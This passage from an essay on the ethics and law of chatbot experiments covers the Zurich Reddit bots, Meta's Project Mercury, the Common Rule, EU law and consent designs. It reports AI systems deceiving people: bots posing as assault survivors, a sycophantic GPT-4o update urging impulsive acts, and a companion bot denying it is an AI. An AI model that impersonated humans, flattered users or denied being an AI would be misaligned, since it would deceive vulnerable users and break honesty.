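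Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reported that Koko neither needed nor received approval from an ethics board. Morris, judging his own experiment, argued that a university would have exempted the work from the usual consent requirements because it collected no identifying information and added no risk. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that people who seek mental health support are vulnerable, and that anyone testing technology on them should be extremely cautious and disclose more than seems necessary. Koko had already withdrawn the feature after a few days because its messages felt "kind of sterile".

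### Invented people on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been secretly posting AI-written comments on the forum, where Reddit users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reported that the bots posted 1,783 comments over four months. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind, and the bots earned 137 of them, or about one for every 13 comments.

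The bots also used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that these included a survivor of sexual assault, a counselor for trauma victims and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. A real survivor might have confided in the bot posing as one, or given weight to its views on assault because of its invented experience. Forum members had not consented to the experiment, and their rules did not allow undisclosed AI comments.

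Unlike Facebook's experiment, this one had gone before an ethics committee. Melanie Nyfeler, a spokeswoman for the university, told Ho (2025) of the Washington Post that the committee had reviewed a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. According to Swissinfo, the researchers had presented four studies in April 2024, and only this one involved bots. The committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers did not follow this advice, as Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported, and they were not required to, because the committee's assessments were not legally binding.

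The university initially stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a university spokesperson promised an investigation and stricter reviews, in which the committee would coordinate with online communities before researchers experimented on them. The researchers decided not to publish their results. They had argued that the findings would help platforms defend themselves against manipulation, while the moderators feared that publication would encourage others to run similar experiments.

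Researchers can study covert persuasion without planting invented people in a forum. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different versions of a chatbot. One version covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Researchers using this kind of design can ask people to join a study of chatbots without revealing what the chatbot will argue, then tell them everything afterwards. They can also compare the results with those from an unmodified chatbot, a comparison that a count of deltas doesn't provide.

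### The study that Meta stopped

In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a deactivation study called Project Mercury. The results became public only in November 2025, in court filings by US school districts that were suing Meta and other social media companies. People who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others, according to Meta's internal documents (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). The filings claim that Meta then called off further work rather than publish the results (Carrier Management, 2025). The plaintiffs also allege that Meta lied to Congress about what it knew (Legal Reader, *Lawsuit*, 2025).

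Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its communications director, Andy Stone, argued in a post quoted by Fast Company that the study had found only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up. This objection is reasonable, and it also applies to the Stanford trial of giving up AI.

But it doesn't justify keeping the results secret. Meta could have published them with that warning, or run a better study that asked people beforehand what they expected and checked whether only the pessimists improved. Stone himself said the results matched those of public studies. The allegations still need some caution, since the plaintiffs chose which documents to quote, and the quoted passages don't give the number of participants or the size of the effects.

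Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published trial is sound. Suppose a chatbot makes its users lonelier by 0.05 standard deviations, and its maker runs 20 trials with 800 people in each arm. Each trial's standard error is also 0.05, so about three of the 20 will find no increase in loneliness by chance. If the maker publishes only those three, readers will conclude that the chatbot makes people less lonely, by about 0.03 standard deviations on average. They could not detect the error by examining the published trials, because each was run properly.

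Also in 2020, Meta took part in a much larger deactivation study whose results it could not suppress. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2026), a team of academics and Meta employees, recruited more than 35,000 consenting Facebook and Instagram users. They paid some to stay off one of the platforms for the six weeks before the US presidential election and others to stay off for only the first of those weeks. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations more among people who stayed off Facebook for six weeks than among those who stayed off for one. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04. These effects are small, and expectations could have influenced them too, but anyone can now examine how the researchers obtained them.

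The agreement with Meta was decisive. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text. The company could not block publication over a result it disliked.

Even so, the academics were not fully independent. Michael Wagner, a communication researcher whom the project had invited to observe its work, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model (2023). Meta's staff handled the raw data and understood it far better than the academics, who didn't always know what to ask for. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later found that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking of posts around the election to show less news from unreliable sources. This altered the ordinary feed that a sister study had used as its control. Outside researchers need a record of changes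 to the product as well as the right to publish.

### In defence of experiments

Companies change their products all the time, usually without knowing whether the change will help or harm users. A company that makes its chatbot warmer for everybody at once exposes all its users to the emotional risk that an experiment would impose on only half of them, and it learns much less. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues made this argument in *Nature* after the Facebook scandal. EPIC quotes them as saying that no one is better off if companies can study users for profit but are penalized for sharing what they find.

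Meyer and colleagues (2019) later found that people judge experiments more harshly than the policies they compare. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, they described situations such as a hospital reminding doctors of safety precautions by printing them on badges or on posters. Most people accepted either policy for all patients, but many objected to randomly assigning patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives. That objection is hard to justify if nobody knows which policy is better, because imposing either one untested could give every patient the worse option.

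Robert Mislavsky and colleagues (2020), by contrast, found that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. The two findings conflict on whether people object to experimenting as such, but both suggest asking whether each condition would be acceptable if a company imposed it on everyone.

Facebook's experiment comes closest to meeting ethical standards. The company already chose which posts people saw, and it had good reason to wonder whether cheerful posts did harm. In Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback*, Michael Luca of Harvard Business School said that a university board would probably have approved the study. Hiding a tenth of friends' good news would bother few people, though hiding nine-tenths of it might bother many. But this defence justifies only the risk, not the lack of informed consent, which a general data policy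 didn't provide.

OkCupid's experiment fails because no dating site could defend giving all its users false scores. The Zurich bots fail too, because nobody would accept a forum full of invented assault survivors. Koko's experiment is harder to judge, because many people would accept a service that offers clearly labelled AI drafts but might not accept one that tries them on adolescents in distress before anyone has checked that the drafts are safe.

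The worry that criticism encourages secrecy is stronger. OkCupid's and Koko's founders announced their experiments, Facebook's researchers published theirs in a journal, and the Zurich team told the moderators what it had done. A company that ran the same kind of experiment and said nothing would have escaped criticism. Morris told Gizmodo that he had gone to Twitter to be transparent and that he shouldn't have tried to discuss the matter there. Meyer and colleagues warned in 2014 that the attacks on Facebook could have a "chilling effect" on valuable research, IU McKinney School of Law reported. In Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm*, the bioethicist Eric Meslin also worried that criticism would drive research underground.

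However, milder criticism would not have led Meta to disclose Project Mercury. If the filings are right, Meta hid the project because of its findings, not because of objections to its methods. Companies that disclose their experiments should not fare worse than those that don't, but the way to achieve that is to require disclosure rather than excuse bad experiments.

### Lessons for chatbot trials

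Researchers should ask for consent to each particular study, separately from the terms of service, and let people decline without losing access to the product. Rudder was right that people may behave differently if they know exactly what a study is about, but researchers can still tell them that there is a study and ask them to agree to learn its purpose later.

Withholding a hypothesis from participants is different from telling them something false that they might act on. A participant who knows she is talking to a machine can at least partly discount its stories about a divorce. The Reddit users couldn't, because they thought a person was speaking. Researchers also need to check that participants understand a disclosure, because a label like Koko's protects only people who notice and understand it.

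Reviewers have to see the whole plan, including the company's part in it, before the experiment starts, and be able to stop it. Cornell's board did not review Facebook's intervention because Facebook had carried it out. Zurich's committee saw the problems but could only give advice. A company's internal panel may know the product better than either, but its members work for the company whose product is being tested.

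A trial that puts a chatbot into a group chat or a support forum needs the community's agreement, because the person who signed up can't consent for everyone else who will talk to it. Researchers should ask the moderators first, follow the group's rules and tell members which account is the bot. If the moderators refuse, the researchers can build a separate forum and recruit people to it.

Researchers and companies should agree on the terms of publication before anyone sees the results. They can publicly register the outcomes and analysis, set a date for reporting them and give outside authors a contractual right to publish whatever they find. The company may need to check a draft for private information, but it should have a fixed time to do so and no power to remove unwelcome results. The public register should also list trials that stop early, with the reason, so that a company can't hide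 an unfavourable study by calling it flawed.

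## When must a chatbot experiment pass ethics review?

Suppose a university and a chatbot company in the United States each run a trial to test whether a warmer chatbot makes people lonelier. Each gives a random half of 2,000 adults a warm version for a month and the other half a neutral version. If a federal grant funds the university's trial, an ethics board must approve the trial before the first conversation. The company, using its own money and its own users, usually doesn't need anyone's approval, although the participants face the same risks.

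### Whom the Common Rule binds

The difference comes from the Common Rule, a regulation on research with people that many US federal agencies share. Its current version dates from 2018, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published it as the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The government's online edition of the regulations still listed the same sections in July 2026 (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*). The rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. Most universities send privately funded studies to the same boards, but under their own policies.

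The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A test of how a chatbot's warmth affects loneliness meets this definition, but a test that only helps a company choose between two greetings arguably does not. Whether a test counts as research depends on what the investigators want to learn, not on how much harm it might cause.

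A board needs at least five members, including one scientist, one person from outside the sciences and one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest can't take part in a review except to provide information. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and it can halt a study that causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may cancel a study the board has approved, but they can't go ahead with one it has rejected.

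### A change of tone

Suppose 300 adults agree to talk to either a formal or a chatty assistant for 20 minutes and then rate it. This study could be exempt from most of the rule as a "benign behavioral intervention". To qualify, an intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, and it must be unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. The researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. HHS gives the examples of playing an online game and solving puzzles in a noisy room.

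The exemption covers only adults who agree beforehand. Researchers can meet its privacy condition by recording answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants, or by collecting only answers that, if leaked, couldn't expose participants to legal action or damage their job prospects, finances or reputation. Chat logs often fail both tests, because people type names and secrets into the chat. A board must then carry out a limited review of how the researchers will protect the data.

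Suppose the researchers have a federal grant and persuade a company to change its chatbot's tone for 300,000 users without telling them. The exemption no longer applies, because the users haven't agreed to take part. A board could approve the study only by waiving consent, which requires that it meet all five of the rule's conditions.

| Condition for waiving consent | Applied to the secret test of tone |
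|---|---|
| The research involves no more than minimal risk | Probably met, if both tones are ordinary and the test is short |
| The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver | Doubtful, since people can join a study of chatbots without knowing which feature varies |
| If it uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use the information in any other form | Not met if the researchers keep names with the chat logs merely for convenience |
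| The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare | Hard to meet if the company has promised not to share conversations with researchers |
| Whenever appropriate, participants get more information afterwards | Easy to meet, since the company can send everyone a message |

The second condition leaves the most room for argument, because the rule doesn't define "practicably". Asking for consent costs money and puts some people off, but that only makes a study harder. The argument that it is impracticable is stronger for rare outcomes. A trial would need about 574,000 people to detect a 20 percent rise in the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, and no one has recruited that many volunteers for a chatbot trial. But a version suspected of making people suicidal would pose more than minimal risk, so the board couldn't waive consent anyway.

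### A month with a warm chatbot

The British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots was outside the Common Rule, but it could not have been exempt if the rule had applied. Four weeks of weekday conversations are not brief, and Kirk and colleagues were looking for signs of dependence, so they could hardly have assumed there would be no lasting effect.

The board would then have to decide whether the trial posed more than minimal risk. Under the rule, risk is minimal if the expected harm and discomfort are no more likely or severe than those of daily life or of routine physical or psychological examinations. A minimal-risk trial may qualify for expedited review, in which one experienced board member can approve the trial but can't reject it. Otherwise, a majority of the board members at a meeting must approve it.

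A month with a warm chatbot could reasonably count as part of daily life. A third of the British participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and popular assistants are fairly warm by default. But only 4 percent did so every day, and the definition doesn't specify whose daily life counts. Using each participant's own life as the standard would let researchers expose people to more risk because they already face more of it, while a standard based on the average person's life will loosen as chatbots become more seductive. A board that saw this problem might ask whether the ordinary exposure is itself safe, which nobody knew before the trial.

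I would therefore expect a cautious board to hold a full meeting.

Even if a review board judged the risk minimal, it should not waive consent, because Kirk and colleagues showed that asking was practicable by obtaining consent from all their participants.

The rule also says boards should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, which is one of the larger risks of such research. Kirk and colleagues found that moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and a company could use that finding to make a chatbot harder to leave. A US board would have to ignore this possibility, but it could consider effects on the participants, such as changes in their beliefs about AI. In that study, participants with relationship-seeking chatbots ended up 4.9 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI is conscious.

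A federally supported trial of this kind would probably also count as a clinical trial, which the rule defines as any study that assigns people to interventions to evaluate the effects on health-related outcomes, including behavioural ones. If so, a consent form must be posted on a public federal website after recruitment closes and no later than 60 days after the last participant's final visit.

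### A chatbot for people with depression

If researchers give 200 people with depression a chatbot therapist for eight weeks, the chatbot might mishandle a suicidal message, or a participant might put off finding a human therapist. Few boards would call that minimal risk, so the trial would need a full review and participants' consent. The consent form would have to state whether participants can get treatment or compensation if the trial injures them.

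The board must find the risks reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Where appropriate, it must check that the researchers will monitor the data for signs of harm. People who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence need extra safeguards. Depression alone doesn't make someone unable to decide, but a person who can't afford therapy may accept risks she would otherwise refuse.

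Boards count only the risks that the research adds. If participants already talk to a chatbot every night, a trial that asks half of them to stop at ten o'clock adds less risk than one that gives a chatbot to people who have never used it. This favours trials that reduce exposure, though suddenly taking a chatbot away from someone who relies on it has risks too.

### Medical devices and Maryland

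A trial of a chatbot for depression may also come under medical-device law, which applies to companies whether or not they take federal money. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's briefing *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a product can be a device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. A language model that is a device when offered as a treatment for depression could therefore be unregulated when offered as a friend.

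The device-trial regulation, eCFR's *§ 812.2 Applicability*, covers clinical investigations of a device's safety and effectiveness, with some exceptions. If the device poses a significant risk, the trial can't start until the FDA approves an application, according to the College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #40 Research Studies Involving Investigational Medical Devices*. Trials of lower-risk devices don't need an application, but they still need an ethics board's approval and informed consent. A rule the FDA finalized in December 2023 lets boards waive consent for some minimal-risk investigations, on conditions like those in the Common Rule.

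Most mental health apps avoid FDA review by presenting themselves as wellness products. By November 2025 the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health. Its advisory committee met that month to discuss generative AI for psychiatric conditions. Many people who are depressed talk to broadly available AI tools, but FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair said the meeting would not focus on them.

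In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes judging risk by how far the software directs the user or acts on their behalf, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. The law firm Covington & Burling notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be years away. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for close monitoring afterwards. For a chatbot therapist, that could mean learning about some harms from patients instead of from trial participants. RAPS's *GenAI* reported that the agency had received more than 500 comments.

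State law can fill part of the gap, because the Common Rule leaves stricter state protections in force. The best-known example, a Maryland law passed in 2002, requires anyone who conducts research on people to follow the federal regulations, whoever funds the work. It also lets the public inspect the minutes of ethics boards. In 2014, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook and OkCupid had broken the law, and asked the state's attorney general to act.

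Under one reading of Maryland law, the Common Rule would apply to a company's well-being trial if it included people in the state. A trial of users nationwide would almost certainly include some unless the company excluded them. But Maryland uses the federal definition of research, so a company can still argue that it was only testing a product. That argument is weaker if the company publishes the results in a scientific journal, which gives companies another reason not to publish.

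### What European law adds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both companies and universities. It prohibits using data about a person's physical or mental health unless one of several exceptions applies. A depression score is health data, and so is a message in which a user mentions her antidepressants. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. A classifier that searches chats for signs of suicidal planning therefore produces health data, even if no user mentions a diagnosis.

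One exception is explicit consent. Another allows scientific research under EU or national law, with safeguards such as collecting no more data than necessary and replacing names with codes. In the regulation's preamble, research is a broad term that includes privately funded work. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has said that research projects should follow the methodological and ethical standards of their field. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition under which research could also serve a commercial interest.

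So a US company has a reason to say that its test isn't research, because research brings duties. A company in Europe may want to call its test research to qualify for an exception, but regulators can then ask what ethical standards it followed. The GDPR governs how data is handled and doesn't require an ethics board to approve a change in a chatbot's personality. Users who agree to the use of their data also haven't thereby agreed to the experiment. Whether a behavioural study needs a board's approval depends largely on national law and the institution's own rules.

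The EU's AI Act governs the chatbot itself. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The same applies to systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. An ordinary change of tone would not meet this test, but a companion chatbot might if, to keep isolated users talking, it told them their families didn't love them.

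The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a chatbot built for one university trial would normally fall outside it. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Under its procedure for real-world testing, the developer submits a plan to a national authority and obtains informed consent from participants, who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. As adopted in 2024, the Act scheduled this procedure to apply from August 2026.

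These consent rules would rarely help chatbot users, because the procedure is for systems on a list of high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing. Companionship isn't on the list. Emotion recognition is, but the Act defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data, so software that detects sadness in a user's voice may qualify, while software that detects it in what she types does not. The procedure also doesn't cover a company that A/B tests two versions of a chatbot already on the market, because that isn't a pre-release test.

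### When does a product test become an experiment on well-being?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

In an explanation published that May, OpenAI said that its automated evaluations had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' approval. Later trials have shown that such approval is a poor guide, since people tend to prefer a flattering chatbot even when its advice is no more useful.

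A rule based on what a company wants to learn puts the heaviest burden on companies that look for harm. Under the Common Rule's definition, OpenAI's A/B test probably wasn't research, because its purpose was to decide whether to release an update. If the company had also asked users how lonely they felt, to learn how flattery affects people, the test would have looked much more like an experiment on their emotions, even though the users would have had the same conversations.

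Whether an experiment needs ethics review should depend on what the change could foreseeably do to people. Moving a button needs no review, but changing how a chatbot responds to grief, anger or declarations of love does, even if the company measures only clicks. If the company suspects that a version is harmful, or tests it on people because they are vulnerable, it should also ask participants for consent.

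Ethics review should cover releases as well as tests. OpenAI ran its A/B test on a small number of users before releasing the update to ChatGPT's users at large. If only randomized tests needed approval, a company could avoid the delay by giving an untested version to everyone. After the update, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour and to let some users opt in to early testing. Opting in is closer to consent than an ordinary A/B test, but people who volunteer to try unfinished software may be less vulnerable than the people it would hurt.

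Mark Warner and other US senators have tried to require more by introducing the DETOUR Act in 2019, 2021 and 2023. The bill would have covered online platforms with more than 100 million monthly users. According to The Deep Dive's *Bipartisan Group of US Senators Reintroduce Bill to Protect Consumers*, the third version would have made these platforms disclose behavioural and psychological experiments, obtain users' informed consent and set up an internal "Independent Review Board". That version lapsed without becoming law when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

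The bill would have closed much of the gap for ChatGPT, but it would not have covered a companion app with 20 million devoted users. Requiring consent for every behavioural experiment could also backfire. If people had to approve every trivial menu test, they would soon click "agree" without reading, even when a company wanted to test something that mattered.

### Who reviewed the recent trials

Researchers have used three different routes to get recent chatbot trials approved.

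| Trial | What participants did | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Media Lab and OpenAI | Used assigned versions of ChatGPT for four weeks | A university board |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI for two weeks or one day | Stanford University's board |
| Kirk and colleagues | Talked to warmer or colder chatbots for four weeks | The AI Security Institute's Responsible Research Process and an Oxford Internet Institute committee |
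| Akbulut and colleagues | Discussed relationships with a chatbot for five days | "An internal ethics board" |

A company can get outside review without any new law by running the study with a university, as in the MIT trial. In the British trial, the government institute had staff who understood how to alter a model's activations, while the Oxford committee belonged to a separate institution. Two reviews take longer, and each reviewer may assume the other has checked the difficult part, but a study has to satisfy both.

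Akbulut and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, and in describing their design they don't identify the board's members or say whether any came from outside the company. Their trial seems no more dangerous than the others. It was shorter than the British one, and participants could have their data deleted afterwards. But readers can't look up who runs "an internal ethics board" or which rules bind it, as they can for Stanford's board.

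### Should companies review their own experiments?

The best argument for internal boards is that they can cover experiments that would otherwise get no review. Companies run too many tests for a university committee that meets once a month to review. An internal board can see unreleased models and past complaints, and can ask an engineer what a change does. Some problems may appear only when people use the system. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, and they rewrote its instructions before the main trial. A board that had read only the written plan could easily have missed this.

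However, the members of an internal board depend for their pay and promotion on the company whose product they are judging. They may hesitate to delay a release that colleagues have spent months preparing. They may also reject a study because it could embarrass the company by finding harm. Meta's alleged decision to suppress its own deactivation study shows why that matters. If the board never publishes its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it rejected a trial to protect participants from risk or to protect the company from bad news.

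University boards have conflicts of interest too. Their universities want grants and prestige, and the Common Rule requires only one member from outside the institution. But it also bars members from deciding on studies in which they have a conflicting interest, and it prevents university officials from overruling a rejection. Companies could adopt both rules now. The second matters more, because a board is only advisory if a chief executive can overrule its rejections.

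The law professor Ryan Calo proposed in 2013 that companies create "consumer subject review boards", modelled on university boards, to examine research on their customers. These could be internal, or several companies could pay for a shared board whose members work for none of them. A shared board would see similar experiments at different companies and could notice if one company was taking unusual risks.

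Companies can already hire independent ethics boards, which review many drug trials for a fee. But a board that rejects too many studies may lose customers. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office sent three such boards a plan for testing a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected it and one approved it. A company that can choose its board can keep applying until one approves, so a sound system would have to show each board what the others had decided about the same experiment.

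## What counts as consent when participants cannot be told everything?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a warm companion chatbot makes people dependent on it. If they tell participants this, participants may hide their attachment or try not to form one. If they say nothing, people sign up for a month with the chatbot without knowing about the risk the trial is meant to measure.

HHS's *The Belmont Report*, a 1979 statement of the principles behind US research rules, sets conditions for leaving something out of a consent form. The omission must be truly necessary to the study, and no undisclosed risk may be more than minimal. Researchers must also have an adequate plan for debriefing participants, which means telling them afterwards what was studied and what was held back. They may never hide a risk to persuade people to join. The report also proposes telling people as much as a "reasonable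 volunteer" would need to know. That may be more than a patient would need, because a volunteer takes on risks she could avoid. In a chatbot trial, a reasonable volunteer would want to know that she might miss the chatbot after she loses access to it.

### Hypotheses, arms and lies

Researchers can usually disclose a risk without disclosing the hypothesis. In a trial comparing a warm chatbot with a neutral one, they can warn all participants that people sometimes grow attached to chatbots without saying that they expect more attachment to the warm version. Withholding this prediction doesn't deprive participants of a reason to refuse, because they don't know which version they will get and the warning covers the riskier one.

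The warning itself may change how people behave. The trial then estimates the average of

Y(warm, warned) − Y(neutral, warned)

and not the effect on users who have had no warning. If the warning makes everyone report 3 points less sadness, both averages fall and the difference stays the same. But if people hold back only from the warm chatbot, the trial will understate how warmth affects unwarned users. Researchers should accept that loss of accuracy, which may be small. When the team testing a mental health app in Mexico told some participants what it expected to find, the app's apparent benefits did not grow.

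Researchers can also withhold the arm, provided the form covers the risks of every arm. Akbulut and colleagues did not tell participants whether or how their chatbot was personalised. But they presented the questionnaire that informed one version as an eligibility check. It asked about divorce, bankruptcy, serious illness and homelessness. People may tell a recruiter about a bankruptcy and not want a chatbot to bring it up. Anyone using this design should state beforehand that a chatbot may use the answers, which wouldn't reveal who is in which arm. (The paper's ethics statement does name the internal board that approved the trial. It was Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which independent academics chair.)

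Concealing which arm participants are in is harder to justify when the arm determines whether they are talking to a person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed issues with a human or an AI without knowing which. Such concealment is defensible for a short exchange of arguments, but not for a month of personal conversations, because people may tell a machine things they would never tell a stranger.

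Lying to participants goes further than withholding information from them. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) point out in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* that patients in an ordinary drug trial know they may get a placebo. In some placebo research, investigators instead tell patients that a dummy treatment is a painkiller.

A chatbot's replies can mislead participants about something the consent form disclosed. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants spent a month chatting with a companion called Day. The consent form explained that the AI mimicked human behaviour, but the designers had also instructed Day to present itself as human. When a participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day replied that it wasn't an AI. The *Belmont Report* requires truthful answers to direct questions about the research, and that should include answers from a chatbot the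 researchers have built. If they instruct it to present itself as human, the instructions need an exception for anyone who asks whether it is.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code, which Miller and colleagues quote, permits deception only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. It also forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause severe emotional distress. So researchers could not promise someone permanent access to a companion chatbot and then switch it off to measure the person's grief.

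Some lies are much smaller. Akbulut and colleagues told participants that part of their bonus depended on how well they did a task, then paid everyone the maximum. Nobody lost money, but the researchers did not disclose the lie in either of the debriefing texts they published.

### Ways to ask

For most chatbot trials, the best approach is to describe the purpose and risks fully and conceal only the arms. The main weakness is that many participants will guess their arm, because warmth in a chatbot is easy to notice, and may then report the effects they expect warmth to have. Researchers can check for this by asking participants to guess their arm and the hypothesis after the last outcome question. If few guess correctly, this bias can't explain much of the measured effect.

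If knowing even the general purpose of a study would spoil the results, researchers can ask people to agree in advance to some concealment. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested chatbots with hidden incentives. Its consent form included the sentence "we will not describe all study details up front", and participants received a full debriefing afterward. The conversations were about fictional scenarios, so bad advice was less likely to hurt anyone. The consent form for *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) included a warning that information might be inaccurate, and participants who had heard potentially false claims received a correction before leaving.

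Miller and colleagues call this approach "authorized deception" and want franker wording if researchers will lie to participants. Their model form states that the investigators have "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", that an independent committee has checked the description of the major risks, and that participants will receive an explanation later.

*Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* objects that people who know something is hidden may try to guess what it is, and that some may become anxious. As a partial remedy, *Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests naming the area in which deception may occur. A chatbot trial could tell people that they may be misled about the chatbot's settings, but will not be misled about its risks or who will read their messages.

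There is little evidence on whether such warnings distort results. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment by Wiener and Erker, who warned half of 68 psychology students that they might be misinformed and found no difference in the students' judgments of a rape case. With 34 students in each group, Wiener and Erker could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, and psychology students may expect deception even without a warning.

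Economists also worry that deception makes people suspicious of researchers. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, tested more than 2,000 people and found that giving them a false purpose for the study did not change how honestly they reported coin flips and die rolls. This is weak evidence about whether people would admit to missing a chatbot. Miller and colleagues propose a better test, which is to randomly assign people in a real trial to different consent forms and compare the results. Researchers could do this cheaply in a chatbot trial, but every form would have to describe the risks.

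Researchers who conceal anything have to debrief everyone, including people who quit. Akbulut and colleagues messaged all participants who had completed at least one session. The psychologists' code lets researchers delay debriefing until they have collected all their data, which could be a month after the last conversation if there is a follow-up survey. Researchers should immediately explain anything that affects participants' welfare, and delay explaining only the hypothesis. Miller and colleagues argue that debriefing doesn't cancel the wrong of deceiving someone, just as compensation doesn't cancel the violation of a right. People should therefore agree to the concealment beforehand.

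A company could also recruit a standing panel of users who agree to a class of experiments and answer a short monthly survey. It could then change the chatbot for randomly chosen members without announcing each test. Because the surveys would arrive whether or not a test was running, members would have less reason to give the answers they thought the company wanted. But people who join panels may differ from other users, and monthly questions about loneliness may make members think about it more.

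Medical researchers have come close to this design. In *The postcard intervention against depression among community-dwelling older adults*, people first agree to an observational study. The researchers then randomly select some of them and ask for their consent to the intervention, while the others stay in the observational study and are not told about the intervention. *The HIM (Health for Izhevsk Men) trial protocol* includes a general agreement to be contacted about later research. Both designs allow researchers to ask for consent a second time, which a chatbot panel would not.

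Panel members therefore need firm limits on the experiments, such as allowing changes only to tone or memory and for at most four weeks. They also need an easy way to leave, and they should have to renew their agreement every year. General consent could not cover testing a version that the company suspected of making people suicidal, but it could cover comparing the current version with one designed to be safer.

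In 1979 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed randomizing people before asking for their consent. *Zelen design clinical trials* (Simon, Shortreed and DeBar, 2021) describes two forms. With single consent, researchers approach only the people assigned to the new treatment, and the controls carry on as usual, generally without being contacted. With double consent, researchers ask each group to accept its assigned treatment. Either way, people don't learn about a treatment they won't get. *A Web-Based Intervention (MotivATE) to Increase Attendance at an Eating Disorder Service* raises the concern that learning about it would demoralize the control group and lead some to skip their clinic appointments.

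Zelen's design dilutes the measured effect, as an encouragement design does. If half the people refuse, the trial needs four times as many participants. In *A 12-month structured exercise reduces epicardial adipose volume in a frequency-dependent manner*, 13 of 156 people declined after randomization. Making up for that would take about 19 percent more participants.

Zelen's design rarely suits chatbots. Simon and colleagues explain that it works best when outcomes come from existing records, and no record shows how lonely someone is. A company could use the design to offer random users an optional night-time limit and compare hours of use from its logs. Secretly making chatbots warmer would not qualify, because the design requires an open offer that people are free to refuse.

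Finally, a company could announce a trial and include everyone who doesn't opt out. This causes the least selection, but the company can't tell whether people who stay in agreed or never read the email, and people in distress may be the least likely to read it. Silence isn't informed consent, so a trial under the US rules would also need a waiver. Some studies have a good reason to ask for consent late. *Changing the default for tobacco-cessation treatment in an inpatient setting* postponed consent until after treatment because it was testing the default itself, and an opt-in trial might have excluded the smokers whom a new default would help. That reason doesn't apply to a trial of a chatbot's warmth, which doesn't test a default.

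### A form for a month with a companion

For a trial that compares warm and neutral companions, part of the consent form might read:

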